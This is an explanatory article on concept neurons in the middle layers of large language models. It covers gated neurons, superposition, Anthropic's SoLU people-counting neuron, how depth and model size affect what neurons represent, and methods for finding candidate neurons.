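# Concept neurons in the middle layers of large language models

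## What a neuron is, and the neuron that responds to counts of people

A concept neuron is a single unit inside a large language model whose activity seems to follow an abstract idea that a person can name, rather than any one word. Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Training sets their billions of numerical weights, so people have to work out afterwards what those weights compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this by breaking a network into components that a person can understand. A unit with one nameable function would be especially convenient for this work.

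*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reported the best-known example, a neuron that appeared to fire on numbers only when they count people. It would fire on the "forty" in "a crew of forty", for example, but not in "a stack of forty". Explaining this claim requires some technical background.

### From text to a single neuron

A model first splits text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, numerals and punctuation marks. Anthropic's models split "nappies" into three tokens, "n", "app" and "ies". At each token position, the model keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as little more than a lookup of the token itself. A stack of transformer blocks then updates it. Each block has two parts that read from the stream and add their results back to it.

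Attention, the first part, moves information between positions, so the stream at "forty" can contain information about "crew" two words earlier. It moves information only forward, so the stream at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately. It contains many hidden units, which are the neurons. After the last block, the model turns the stream at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

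In the plain design, each neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out, both of the same length as the residual stream vector x:

```
activation = f(w_in · x)
added to the stream = activation × w_out
```

The dot product w_in · x is large when the stream points the same way as w_in. The function f is the nonlinearity. The simplest choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. GELU is a smooth approximation of ReLU. If w_in · x is 3, a ReLU neuron adds three times its output vector to the stream, and if it is −3, the neuron adds nothing. The output vector is fixed after training, so only its multiplier changes from token to token. The MLP layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add.

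Most current models use a slightly more complicated unit. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such units, list the open model families OLMo, Llama and Gemma among those with a gated MLP layer, in which every neuron has two input vectors instead of one:

```
activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)
```

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), another smooth relative of ReLU, which some papers call Swish. (Gemma puts GELU in its place.) The neuron still adds its activation times w_out to the stream. What changes is the range of the activation. Take a neuron whose gate input, w_gate · x, is 2 and whose up input, w_up · x, is −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, and 1.76 × −3 is about −5.3. The neuron has fired hard, and it adds its output vector in reverse. The four possible combinations of sign look like this for inputs of the same size:

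| Gate input | Up input | SiLU of gate input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.7 |

When the gate input is negative the gate is nearly closed, since SiLU never falls below about −0.28, but a little still gets through.

A gated neuron's activation can therefore be positive or negative, and the two signs may need different labels. Cammarata counts them separately as "neuron poles" in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) defines a pole as "each sign of a neuron's activation". Which pole is positive is an accident of training, because reversing the signs of both w_up and w_out flips every activation but leaves the neuron's output unchanged. So there is no good reason to collect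 only a gated neuron's largest positive activations, although people who learned on ReLU networks tend to do this.

A description of what makes a neuron fire can miss what the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John, in one case for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only on negative activations, so in practice the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. An automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention John.

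In the second case, Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the direction for predicting the word "again". On 67.7% of the tokens in their sample, its gate input was positive and its up input negative, and the strongest such firings tended to come before adverbs like "meanwhile" or "later". Its strongest firings with both inputs positive followed no obvious pattern. The link to "again" appeared only when both inputs were negative, about 17% of the time, for instance on the "once" of "once again". These activations are positive but small because the gate is nearly closed, so a list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have left them out. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, a 2026 ICLR paper, makes the more general point that the negative side of smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU matters to the model's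 computation and that neuron studies have mostly overlooked it.

### Why look at single neurons, and why doubt them

Nothing in these formulas says that a neuron has to mean anything. The argument for looking there first is about coordinates.

Rotating every vector in the residual stream in the same way, and rotating all the weights that read from the stream or write to it to match, changes the individual numbers in the stream but not the model's output. The 500th number in the stream therefore has no special status, and researchers have to search for meaningful directions. The inside of an MLP layer is different because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Because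 the rotation changes the result, the axes along which the nonlinearity acts are special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It gives some reason to expect the network's features (the separate properties of the text that it represents) to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The same reasoning applies to gated neurons, since the gate also acts on each unit separately.

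Image models gave researchers some early encouragement, because they found neurons in them for curves, dog heads and cars. One team wrote two papers presenting seven lines of evidence on a handful of curve detectors, aiming to establish that at least some neurons detect what they appear to detect.

They also found neurons that seemed to make no sense. The standard example, from an image model, responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A neuron that responds to both a grocery store's sign and the shelves inside is responding to things that look different but are obviously linked, so most people would not call it polysemantic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron gets called polysemantic can depend on what the researcher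 counts as one concept. Elhage and colleagues could not entirely rule out that a cat's paw and the front of a car have something deep in common, but they thought this was the less simple explanation.

The leading explanation for why a network mixes unrelated things in one neuron has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. For example, a layer with two neurons spans a plane, which has room for only two features at right angles to each other, but it could hold three as arrows 120 degrees apart. When the first feature is present at strength 1, reading along its own arrow gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a later ReLU can clip to zero. Two neurons can therefore represent all three features, provided that the features seldom occur together. (When two of them do, each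 reads as only 0.5.) Real layers have thousands of neurons, and spaces that large have room for enormous numbers of directions that are nearly at right angles, so features can interfere with each other much less than in the plane. Most properties of text are also rare, which makes interference less frequent. A given sentence is unlikely to involve base64 code, Gospel authorship and nappies together.

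Superposition makes individual neurons harder to interpret. In the two-neuron layer, no arrangement of the three arrows lets each neuron stand for just one feature. If superposition is the general rule, a few important features may each have their own neuron, but the rest will look jumbled to anyone who reads the neurons one at a time.

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, though, and superposition is one explanation for them. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and describes ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The easiest to picture is a layer with exactly as many features as neurons, where the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons' axes. Every neuron would then respond to several features, even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

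The problem seemed worse in language models than in image models. By October 2023, Anthropic had concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to mixtures. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Not everyone now thinks the move was necessary. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague found the image-model circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. In the 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that they misread the circuit, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination.

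### The report of June 2022

Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* belongs to the years when most interpretability researchers took polysemantic neurons in language models as a fact and wanted a way around it. Its idea was to change the model so that features have more reason to settle on single neurons. The usual GELU nonlinearity is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x), in which each neuron's value depends on its own input alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers taking nearly everything:

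```
SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)
```

A large input to one neuron now shrinks the outputs of the others. For four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax gives each 4 a share of about 0.48 and each 1 a share of about 0.02. Multiplying the inputs by their shares gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), which the paper rounds to (2, 0, 2, 0). More importantly, this weakens the signal of a feature that the network spreads across many neurons. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0), where the feature has a neuron to itself, passes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1), where it is spread over four, shrinks to a quarter in every place.

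In blinded ratings, more SoLU neurons than ordinary ones looked readable at a glance. But SoLU models needed an extra normalisation step (LayerNorm) to perform as well as ordinary models, and that step may reintroduce some superposition.

The team found the people-counting neuron while exploring SoLU models they had trained in several sizes. Their examples come from the models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest of which has about 50 billion parameters. Neurons near the beginning and end of the stack mostly seemed to assemble words from tokens and take them apart again, while those in the middle seemed to respond to ideas. The people-counting neuron is the paper's first example of such a middle-layer neuron, and the paper describes it in one sentence and one figure. According to the caption, the neuron appears to fire on numbers, whether numerals or number words, "when and only when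 the number enumerates people".

The phrase "when and only when" contains two claims. "Only when" is about precision, the share of tokens the neuron fires on that really are counts of people. "When" is about recall, the share of all counts of people in a body of text that the neuron fires on. The paper measures neither for this neuron. Recall is harder to judge from a display of firings, because a passage chosen for a strong firing can't show the cases where the label fits and the neuron doesn't fire. Elhage and colleagues raise this worry about their own ratings, since a neuron could be firing on just a subset of the pattern without the raters noticing.

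The caption is also hard to take literally, because English usually puts the number before the thing it counts, and a neuron's activation at each token depends only on the text up to that point. A text that begins "In the hall we counted 30" could continue with "guests" or "chairs", but every neuron has the same activation at "30" in both cases. The people-counting neuron therefore can't fire at "30" for guests and stay inactive for chairs. It can track whether the earlier text has already established that people are being counted ("a crew of forty") or has made that likely (a paragraph about a hospital's staff, and then a number). The Anthropic team may well have meant this, and it is arguably a more interesting thing for one neuron to track, but it is a claim about expectation, and a looser one than "when and only when".

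The paper acknowledges that this part of the work did not aim to be rigorous or systematic, and presents the findings as a few selected examples of what SoLU had made visible. It describes its investigation of any given neuron as quite superficial compared with the work on curve detectors, which had seven lines of evidence, and says "we wouldn't stand behind our theories of most neurons" with much confidence. The same paper includes a more direct check of a neuron in a one-layer model that appears to fire on base64 text, the long strings of mixed letters and digits in some web addresses. Because the model has no later layers, the researchers could multiply the neuron's output vector by the weights that produce the final predictions and read off its effect. The neuron raises the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowers that of common English words, as the label would suggest. The paper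 reports no such check for the people-counting neuron, which has many more layers between it and the output.

The setting matters as well. The authors say that, informally, they had been unable to find most of these things before they trained SoLU models. So the report is evidence that a network can devote a neuron to something like counts of people when its design pushes features onto single neurons. Whether ordinary models do the same is a separate matter, and the figure can't speak to it. (A SoLU neuron isn't quite the unit of the plain formula, either. Because of the softmax, its activation depends on the inputs of other neurons as well as its own.)

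### An open problem for newcomers

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the paper while at Anthropic, later built Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts on which each neuron in a range of models fires most strongly. He also wrote a long list of open problems for people new to the field. Problem 9.2 is to look for conceptual neurons in the middle layers of larger models, and his example is the neuron for numbers that refer to groups of people. Elsewhere he describes these as numbers that *implicitly* refer to groups of people, which is more accurate than the original caption because the model sees only the text up to that point.

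The exercise needs little equipment. A newcomer browses the site until some neuron's texts seem to share a theme, guesses the theme, and then loads the model and tests the guess on new sentences, some that should make the neuron fire and some that should not. Nanda warned that a consistent pattern in the strongest texts is decent evidence that the neuron responds strongly to that pattern, but little evidence of what else it responds to. He also released his own SoLU models so that people outside Anthropic could study the same nonlinearity. The largest was about the size of GPT-2 Medium, which has some 350 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Anthropic's largest. He suspected that more abstract features might appear only in much larger models than most beginners use.

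As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported finding the people-counting neuron again in a public model. Anthropic has not released its SoLU models, so outsiders can't re-examine the original.

Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the insides of open models, lists a few similar features. One is in layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, roughly the middle of the model, and is labeled "references to numbers and quantities related to groups of people". A sparse autoencoder learned this feature from the residual stream, so it is a direction rather than a neuron, and a language model wrote the label. If the label is correct, something like the concept is present in the middle of an ordinary model, but this doesn't show whether any single neuron carries it.

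The labels are also not very consistent. For a feature in the larger Gemma 2 27B, Neuronpedia gives one machine-written label, "people counts", and another that covers population sizes, seating capacities and other large figures. Only the first would make the feature similar to the 2022 neuron, since a seating capacity is a count of seats. Neuronpedia's label for a learned feature in GPT-2 small, "numbers of people or quantities mentioned in a text", doesn't separate counts of people from other quantities.

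The closest match to an actual neuron that responds to counts of people is number 679 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, halfway up the twelve-layer model. Visitors to Neuronpedia have uploaded descriptions of it as responding to numbers written as English words, phrases that imply plurality, amounts together with the "of" that follows them, and numbers in news articles. None of these descriptions mentions people, and none has a score.

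## Which concepts have been found in middle layers, and how depth and model size matter

A 32-layer model can have nearly half a million neurons, so anyone looking for one that responds to a given concept has to choose which layers to search first. The usual advice is to start in the middle. This advice comes from the contrast Elhage and colleagues noticed between early, middle and late neurons in their SoLU models.

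### From tokens to ideas and back

Early neurons in those models often joined tokens into words. One fired on "ing" when it followed "Trend", and another responded to "Libertarian", which was split into the tokens "Libert" and "arian". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) repeats the "Libertarian" example in its history of the idea. Other early neurons separated different uses of one token. Three responded to "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text, and none of them fired on the English word. Different neurons also responded to "<" in Python code, chat logs and web markup.

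Late neurons did the reverse, converting words the model had already selected into tokens. One in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" as its three tokens, "st", "rag" and "glers".

The middle layers contained neurons whose triggers no list of words could capture. Besides the people-counting neuron, Elhage and colleagues mention one that responds to clauses describing music and one that seems to help read the columns of tables drawn in plain text characters. They also found neurons for famous people and geographic regions. They call the three-part layout very preliminary.

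Researchers knew of such neurons before 2022. In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a unit in a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that responded to the same person or idea in photographs, drawings and written words.

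### How well the pattern holds in other models

The claim about early layers has the best support. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that are normally a single token into two pieces. They then compared the residual stream near the end of the model for the split word and the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, "po|or" ended up close to "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91, where 1 means the same direction), but "err|or" stayed far from "error" (0.48).

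To find where the model joins the pieces of a word, the researchers copied the output of one component at a time from a successful run into a failed one. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second of 32, counting from 0) moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the other run's word. When the words shared their first piece, as "fo|lder" and "fo|od" do, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the same layer's MLP output moved the failed run 53% of the way. So attention brings over the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the current one.

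The joining took up the first 6 to 30% of the layers in the twelve models tested. The number of layers depended on how the model keeps track of word order, not on its size. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which Llama and most other current families use, and five to ten in models with the older learned position vectors.

These experiments treat the MLP layer as a whole, so they don't show that a neuron like the one for "Trending" is responsible for the result. Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP output up and down and saw the result change smoothly, which they take as evidence that the layer doesn't look up stored words one by one. That inference seems weaker, because the scaling happens after the neurons have fired, so a handful of word-specific neurons could also produce a smooth response.

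*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) measured individual neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either at exactly zero or firing. The paper counts a neuron as a token detector if it fires on at least 95% of the occurrences of certain tokens, five at most, and those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, all in the first half of its layers. Most respond to several forms of one word. For example, one in layer 5 fires on "weather" with or without a capital letter. It makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely to come next and "weather" itself less likely. More than 80% of the token detectors similarly make the tokens they detect less likely to come next.

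Still, 5,351 is only about one in 440 of that model's neurons. Far more neurons never fired at all on over 20 million tokens of varied text. They made up over 70% of some early layers in the 66-billion-parameter model, although they may respond to something too rare to have appeared in the text. The second half of the model had almost no silent neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that a model can reserve neurons for tokens because the number of tokens is limited, whereas fine-grained ideas far outnumber the neurons in the higher layers. If so, a middle-layer neuron that responds to only one idea should be an exception.

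In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) came close to the opposite conclusion. They measured how well one or a few neurons could predict each of over 100 properties of text, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons that seemed to track a whole context, such as Python code or French text, were mostly in the middle layers. Early neurons tended to fire on many unrelated word sequences, so the model could identify a compound like "social security" only by combining several neurons. The team adds that existing methods can't determine whether any of the context neurons has a single meaning.

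The two findings are probably compatible. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a very large model can have dedicated neurons for some of them, but there are vastly more pairs and triples of tokens. Broad contexts, like tokens, are relatively few, unlike the fine-grained ideas that Voita and colleagues had in mind. If this is right, the easiest middle-layer neurons to find will be those for broad, common contexts. The people-counting neuron is more specific, because it depends on both a number and an expectation about what the number counts.

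Both of these studies used models with plain MLP layers. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what each neuron reads with what it writes in twelve gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A neuron adds more of what it detected if its output vector points roughly the same way as w_up, one of its input vectors, and removes what it detected if the two point in opposite directions. In all twelve models, adding dominates in the early-middle layers, and the balance shifts towards removal near the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 (of 28) write along or against a direction they also read, compared with a quarter in the model as a whole.

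The match between what a neuron detects and what it writes is rarely close to exact. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that many early-middle neurons fill out concepts with related information, so a neuron might detect "Ireland" and add "Dublin". This remains a hypothesis because they compared weights and did not switch any neurons off. Their result also reverses the order that researchers had found in GPT-2 and OPT, where neurons that remove what they detect, like the one for "weather", appear mostly in early layers. Findings from GPT-2 may therefore not apply to current models.

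The pattern is least clear in the late layers, where neurons do much more than spell out words. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) sorts neurons in eleven models by their effect on the next token. Neurons that strongly raise the probability of a small set of tokens appear from about the midpoint and become more common in later layers, until neurons that strongly lower the probability of a small set outnumber them near the end. Preparation for the output therefore starts in the same layers where one would look for concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports something similar for features that sparse autoencoders learned from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Features tied to the next word were scarce until layers 15 to 17, then their number rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. The number of features for that word's broader category grew only slightly after layer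 15, then held steady until it jumped in the last layer.

The timing also varies by type of word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracks the layer at which the model's eventual prediction first ranks highest. Articles, prepositions and punctuation reach that point early, while content words reach it later because they depend on context from the middle layers.

Some neurons in late layers also have fairly abstract triggers. In layer 29 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that makes one word, "these", more likely in passages about the present time, where "these days" would be a natural continuation.

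Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. So it makes sense to compare the outputs of a neuron in layer 10 and one in layer 20, even if different inputs make them fire.

In a current model with 32 layers, layers 5 to 22 seem a sensible place to start looking for concept neurons. By layer 5 the model has probably joined most of its tokens into words, and after layer 22 neurons that act directly on the next-token prediction become common. These limits are rough, and some neurons with good concept labels lie outside them.

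### How size changes what a neuron responds to

Elhage and colleagues also looked for matching neurons in SoLU models of different sizes. In several cases, one neuron in a small model seemed to correspond to several narrower ones in a larger model, which they call neuron splitting. A small model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, the base-16 notation that programmers use, while a larger one had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, a small model had a neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context, while a larger one had neurons for single tokens of this kind, such as the German "die". The models were trained separately, so no neuron literally splits. The team matched neurons by what they respond to and did not investigate the matches in detail.

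The German example also belongs to a "neuron family". Many neurons in early layers fit the template "token X in language Y", so a researcher who has found one for the German "die" can reasonably look for others with a different token or language. In image models, sorting neurons into such families made some circuits up to 50 times simpler to understand.

Cammarata saw concepts divide in much the same way in image models he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. The larger models had neurons for specific cars, while the smaller ones used one neuron for many kinds of car. He also describes neurons that come to respond to more things during training, which makes a narrow label risky. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

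In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that some properties get a dedicated neuron only at larger sizes and that others split into finer ones. Many stayed the same, or appeared at some sizes and not others with no obvious pattern. In OPT, larger models had more token detectors, but the largest lacked a type of neuron that smaller models used. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten of these neurons, which respond only to position in the text. Each responds to its own set of positions, and together they cover every position without redundancy. Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model had no silent neurons, probably because it applies normalisation at a different point in each block. A difference between two models of different sizes may therefore have nothing to do with size.

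If splitting applies to counts of people, a larger model might have separate neurons for crews, audiences and casualties, while a smaller one might have a single neuron for counts of anything. The number-word neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2 small would fit the second case. This is speculation, since nobody appears to have studied the concept across a series of models.

Larger models may also have neurons for subtler concepts. The evidence comes from blinded ratings of SoLU and ordinary models, in which raters had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of a neuron's strongest firings. They found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones in models with up to 40 layers, but for 42% and 33% in the 64-layer models. Elhage and colleagues don't know why SoLU's advantage shrank. One possibility they suggest is that neurons in the largest model represent more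 sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise, an impression they also got from looking at neurons informally.

The ratings only weakly support the idea that concepts become harder to recognise in larger models. Raters saw 60 neurons from each model, so the difference between the two designs at 64 layers is about five neurons. A bigger problem is that the ordinary models should also have become less readable with size, but they hardly changed. Perhaps the ordinary neurons that raters could explain were simple ones at every size. Even so, discarding a neuron in a large model because no explanation came to mind after two minutes would be a mistake.

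Model size also affects how many neurons matter at once. In 23 open models, inneratom-ai kept only the most strongly firing neurons at each token and measured how many each model needed to keep its prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. A larger model may represent an idea with a more specific neuron, but it also needs many more other neurons at each token.

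### Concept neurons in open models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues give the most detailed set of examples in a current open model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and calculated how much each neuron contributed to the answer. For the Dallas question, this narrowed the set to 257 neurons. They then picked 23 whose machine-written labels looked meaningful, sorted them into six groups, and scaled each group's activations up or down (steering) to see whether the answer changed.

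The table lists some of these neurons and a few from other work. Both models have 32 layers, numbered from 0, and the sign shows whether the label describes positive or negative activations.

| Model | Layer | Neuron | Label | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4 | 13489 (−) | "capital" in several languages | Steering it with five related neurons changed the answer | Arora and colleagues |
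| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5 | 8659 (+) | Places in Texas | Steering it with one related neuron changed the answer | Arora and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19 | 4478 (+) | Statehood | Steering it with five related neurons did not change the top answer | Arora and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21 | 3093 (+) | Texas | Steering it with one related neuron made the model name capitals of other states | Arora and colleagues |
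| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 | 8079 (−) | "is" in statements about state capitals | Steering it alone changed most answers from the capital to the state | Arora and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28 | 2760 (−) | Adds the name John | Its output in two unrelated facts | Shone and Dunlap |
| OLMo-7B | 28 | 4737 (+) | A review is about to follow | Weights and strongest texts | Gerstner and Schütze |
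| OLMo-7B | 29 | 10900 (+) | "these", in passages about the present | Weights and strongest texts | Gerstner and Schütze |

Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly for their readable labels, so the list shows that such neurons exist but is little evidence of how common they are. For most of them, the evidence is also about a group rather than each neuron individually. If steering six neurons together changes an answer, any one of the six might have contributed nothing.

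The depths don't fit the three-part pattern neatly. The group for "capital" has neurons in layers 3, 4, 13, 16, 19 and 20. The one in layer 3 is specific to English, but the one in layer 4 already responds in several languages, so it detects more than a single word. The group that pushes the model towards "Austin" includes a neuron in layer 30 labeled "words ending in 'un'", which fits the pattern better, since a neuron for word endings is roughly what one would expect so close to the output.

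Cammarata describes neurons for the Titanic and Donald Trump in newer models. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that also has a second, rarely seen role connected with the word "tornado". They have published a browsable atlas of the model's neurons. Neuronpedia now covers models as recent as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. Visitors can search its more than 50 million learned features and other vectors by the meaning of their labels.

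### The parts of the people-counting idea

No neuron in the table represents a count of people. That concept combines quantity, plurality and being human, and researchers have studied some of these separately.

The best evidence is for the plural. Arora and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb to match its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". When they kept about 200 neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. When they fixed only those 200, the preference nearly disappeared. These neurons are a tiny share of the model's total of about 459,000, but still many more than a single neuron for "plural". The test sentences they print are about parents, athletes, managers and secretaries, so a neuron that responds only to several people, and not to several chairs, would do as well on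 them as a neuron for plurals in general.

Neuronpedia has number-related features for quantity, but there is less evidence for neurons that represent people. OPT-66B has a neuron in layer 10 that fires on "he", "him" and "himself", but it detects only a few tokens and would miss "the crew". Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that represent facts about people, such as gender and occupation, and explain how such a search can easily go wrong. If politicians' names are compared with random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person will look like a neuron for politicians. By the same reasoning, a neuron that responds to any number will look like a people-counting neuron unless the comparison text contains plenty of numbers that count other things.

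Gated neurons can combine two features because they have two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze found that in most gated neurons these vectors are nearly at right angles, so each can detect something different. In principle, one could detect whether the current token is a number while the other detects whether the text so far is about people. The neuron would then fire strongly and positively only when both are true.

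## How to find a candidate neuron

Researchers can look for a concept neuron by reading the text that makes a given neuron fire, by searching for neurons whose activations change with a given concept, or by taking something the model does, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and calculating which neurons contributed to it. Large models have so many neurons that each method will also find some that look right by chance.

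### Starting from the neuron

The researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, keeps the passages with the most extreme values and reads them for a pattern. Gerstner and Schütze did the first three steps for every neuron in OLMo-7B, using about 20 million tokens of Dolma, a general-purpose training corpus. For each combination of gate and up signs, they kept the 16 texts with the strongest activations, listing each text only once so that one long document couldn't fill the list. Their display cuts each passage off two tokens after the neuron fires, which limits how much the reader's guess is influenced by later text that can't have affected the activation.

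This route can find concepts nobody thought to look for, which is its main advantage. Its results depend heavily on the corpus, which should resemble the model's training data. Gerstner and Schütze chose OLMo partly because its training data is public. The corpus also needs enough relevant examples. A search for a people-counting neuron, for instance, should use a corpus with many numbers that count people and many that count other things. Even then, a pattern that holds in one corpus may not hold in another.

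A larger corpus contains rarer triggers, but it can make the texts that activate a neuron most strongly more misleading. In 300 million tokens of text, Gurnee and colleagues saw a neuron in their smallest Pythia model fire on many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 texts that activated it most strongly did so with the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* (beauty). Someone who read only those 20 texts might have mistaken it for a neuron about beauty in German.

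The texts that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny sample of the texts it fires on. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire 2,000 times in a corpus of 20 million tokens, and a list of 16 texts would show less than 1% of those firings. It is better to sample at several activation levels, with perhaps 20 passages from the top 0.1% of activations, 20 from the rest of the top 1%, and 20 from further down. OpenAI's Neuron viewer, built mainly for GPT-2 small, shows texts from similar ranges.

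The middle of a neuron's activation range probably matters least. Tigges and colleagues found that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most of a neuron's influence on later computation comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But in a model that runs every neuron on every token, a neuron's top 3% on a 20-million-token corpus is 600,000 activations, so 16 texts cover a very small part of even the range that matters most.

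Another way to use all the firings is to average the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. Most turned out to respond to words about the sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. These averages would be less useful for a people-counting neuron, because the token "twelve" can count nurses or parcels.

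Public neuron browsers save much of this work. Neuroscope shows little more than the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and it doesn't cover newer models. Neuronpedia is current and lets visitors run a sentence through a model, see what fires most strongly and try variations, but most of its entries are learned features rather than neurons. For neurons, Tigges and colleagues' atlas covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

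The machine-written labels in these collections are useful as search terms but can be badly wrong. Neuronpedia has two labels for the first neuron in GPT-2 small, neither with a score. One is "words that indicate personal names or locations", and the other, written by a newer language model, mentions a specific basketball player and repeated numerals. Labels and lists of texts may also cover only positive or only negative activations. Neuronpedia shows both for a small model trained on Python code. One neuron in that model has its strongest positive activations on the keyword "for" and its strongest negative activations on the function "sorted".

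An AI agent can also do the browsing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for detecting harmful text, based on the passages that most strongly activated the neurons, machine-written descriptions of them and readings of their output vectors. The neurons, chosen without labelled data, generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

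Finding first-layer neurons may not require a large corpus. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a way to find neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to the surrounding text, using the model's weights and a single sample text, even if the neurons don't fire on that sample. One such neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method approximates how first-layer attention summarises the text so far, so it wouldn't directly apply to middle layers, where neurons also receive the output of many earlier layers.

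### Starting from the concept

A researcher with a concept in mind can write pairs of sentences that differ only in that concept, such as "twelve nurses arrived" and "twelve parcels arrived", and look for neurons whose activations differ between them.

The token at which to compare the activations matters. Comparing them at "twelve" would show nothing, because the noun comes later. At the next token the activations do differ, but so do the words, so any neuron that responds to "nurses" will stand out. It is better to put the noun first and compare the activations at the number:

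```
The nurses came in. I counted twelve
The parcels came in. I counted twelve
```

Now the last token is the same in both, and any difference in activation must come from the earlier text. The simplest score for a neuron is the difference between its two averages:

```
score = mean activation at "twelve" after people
        − mean activation at "twelve" after things
```

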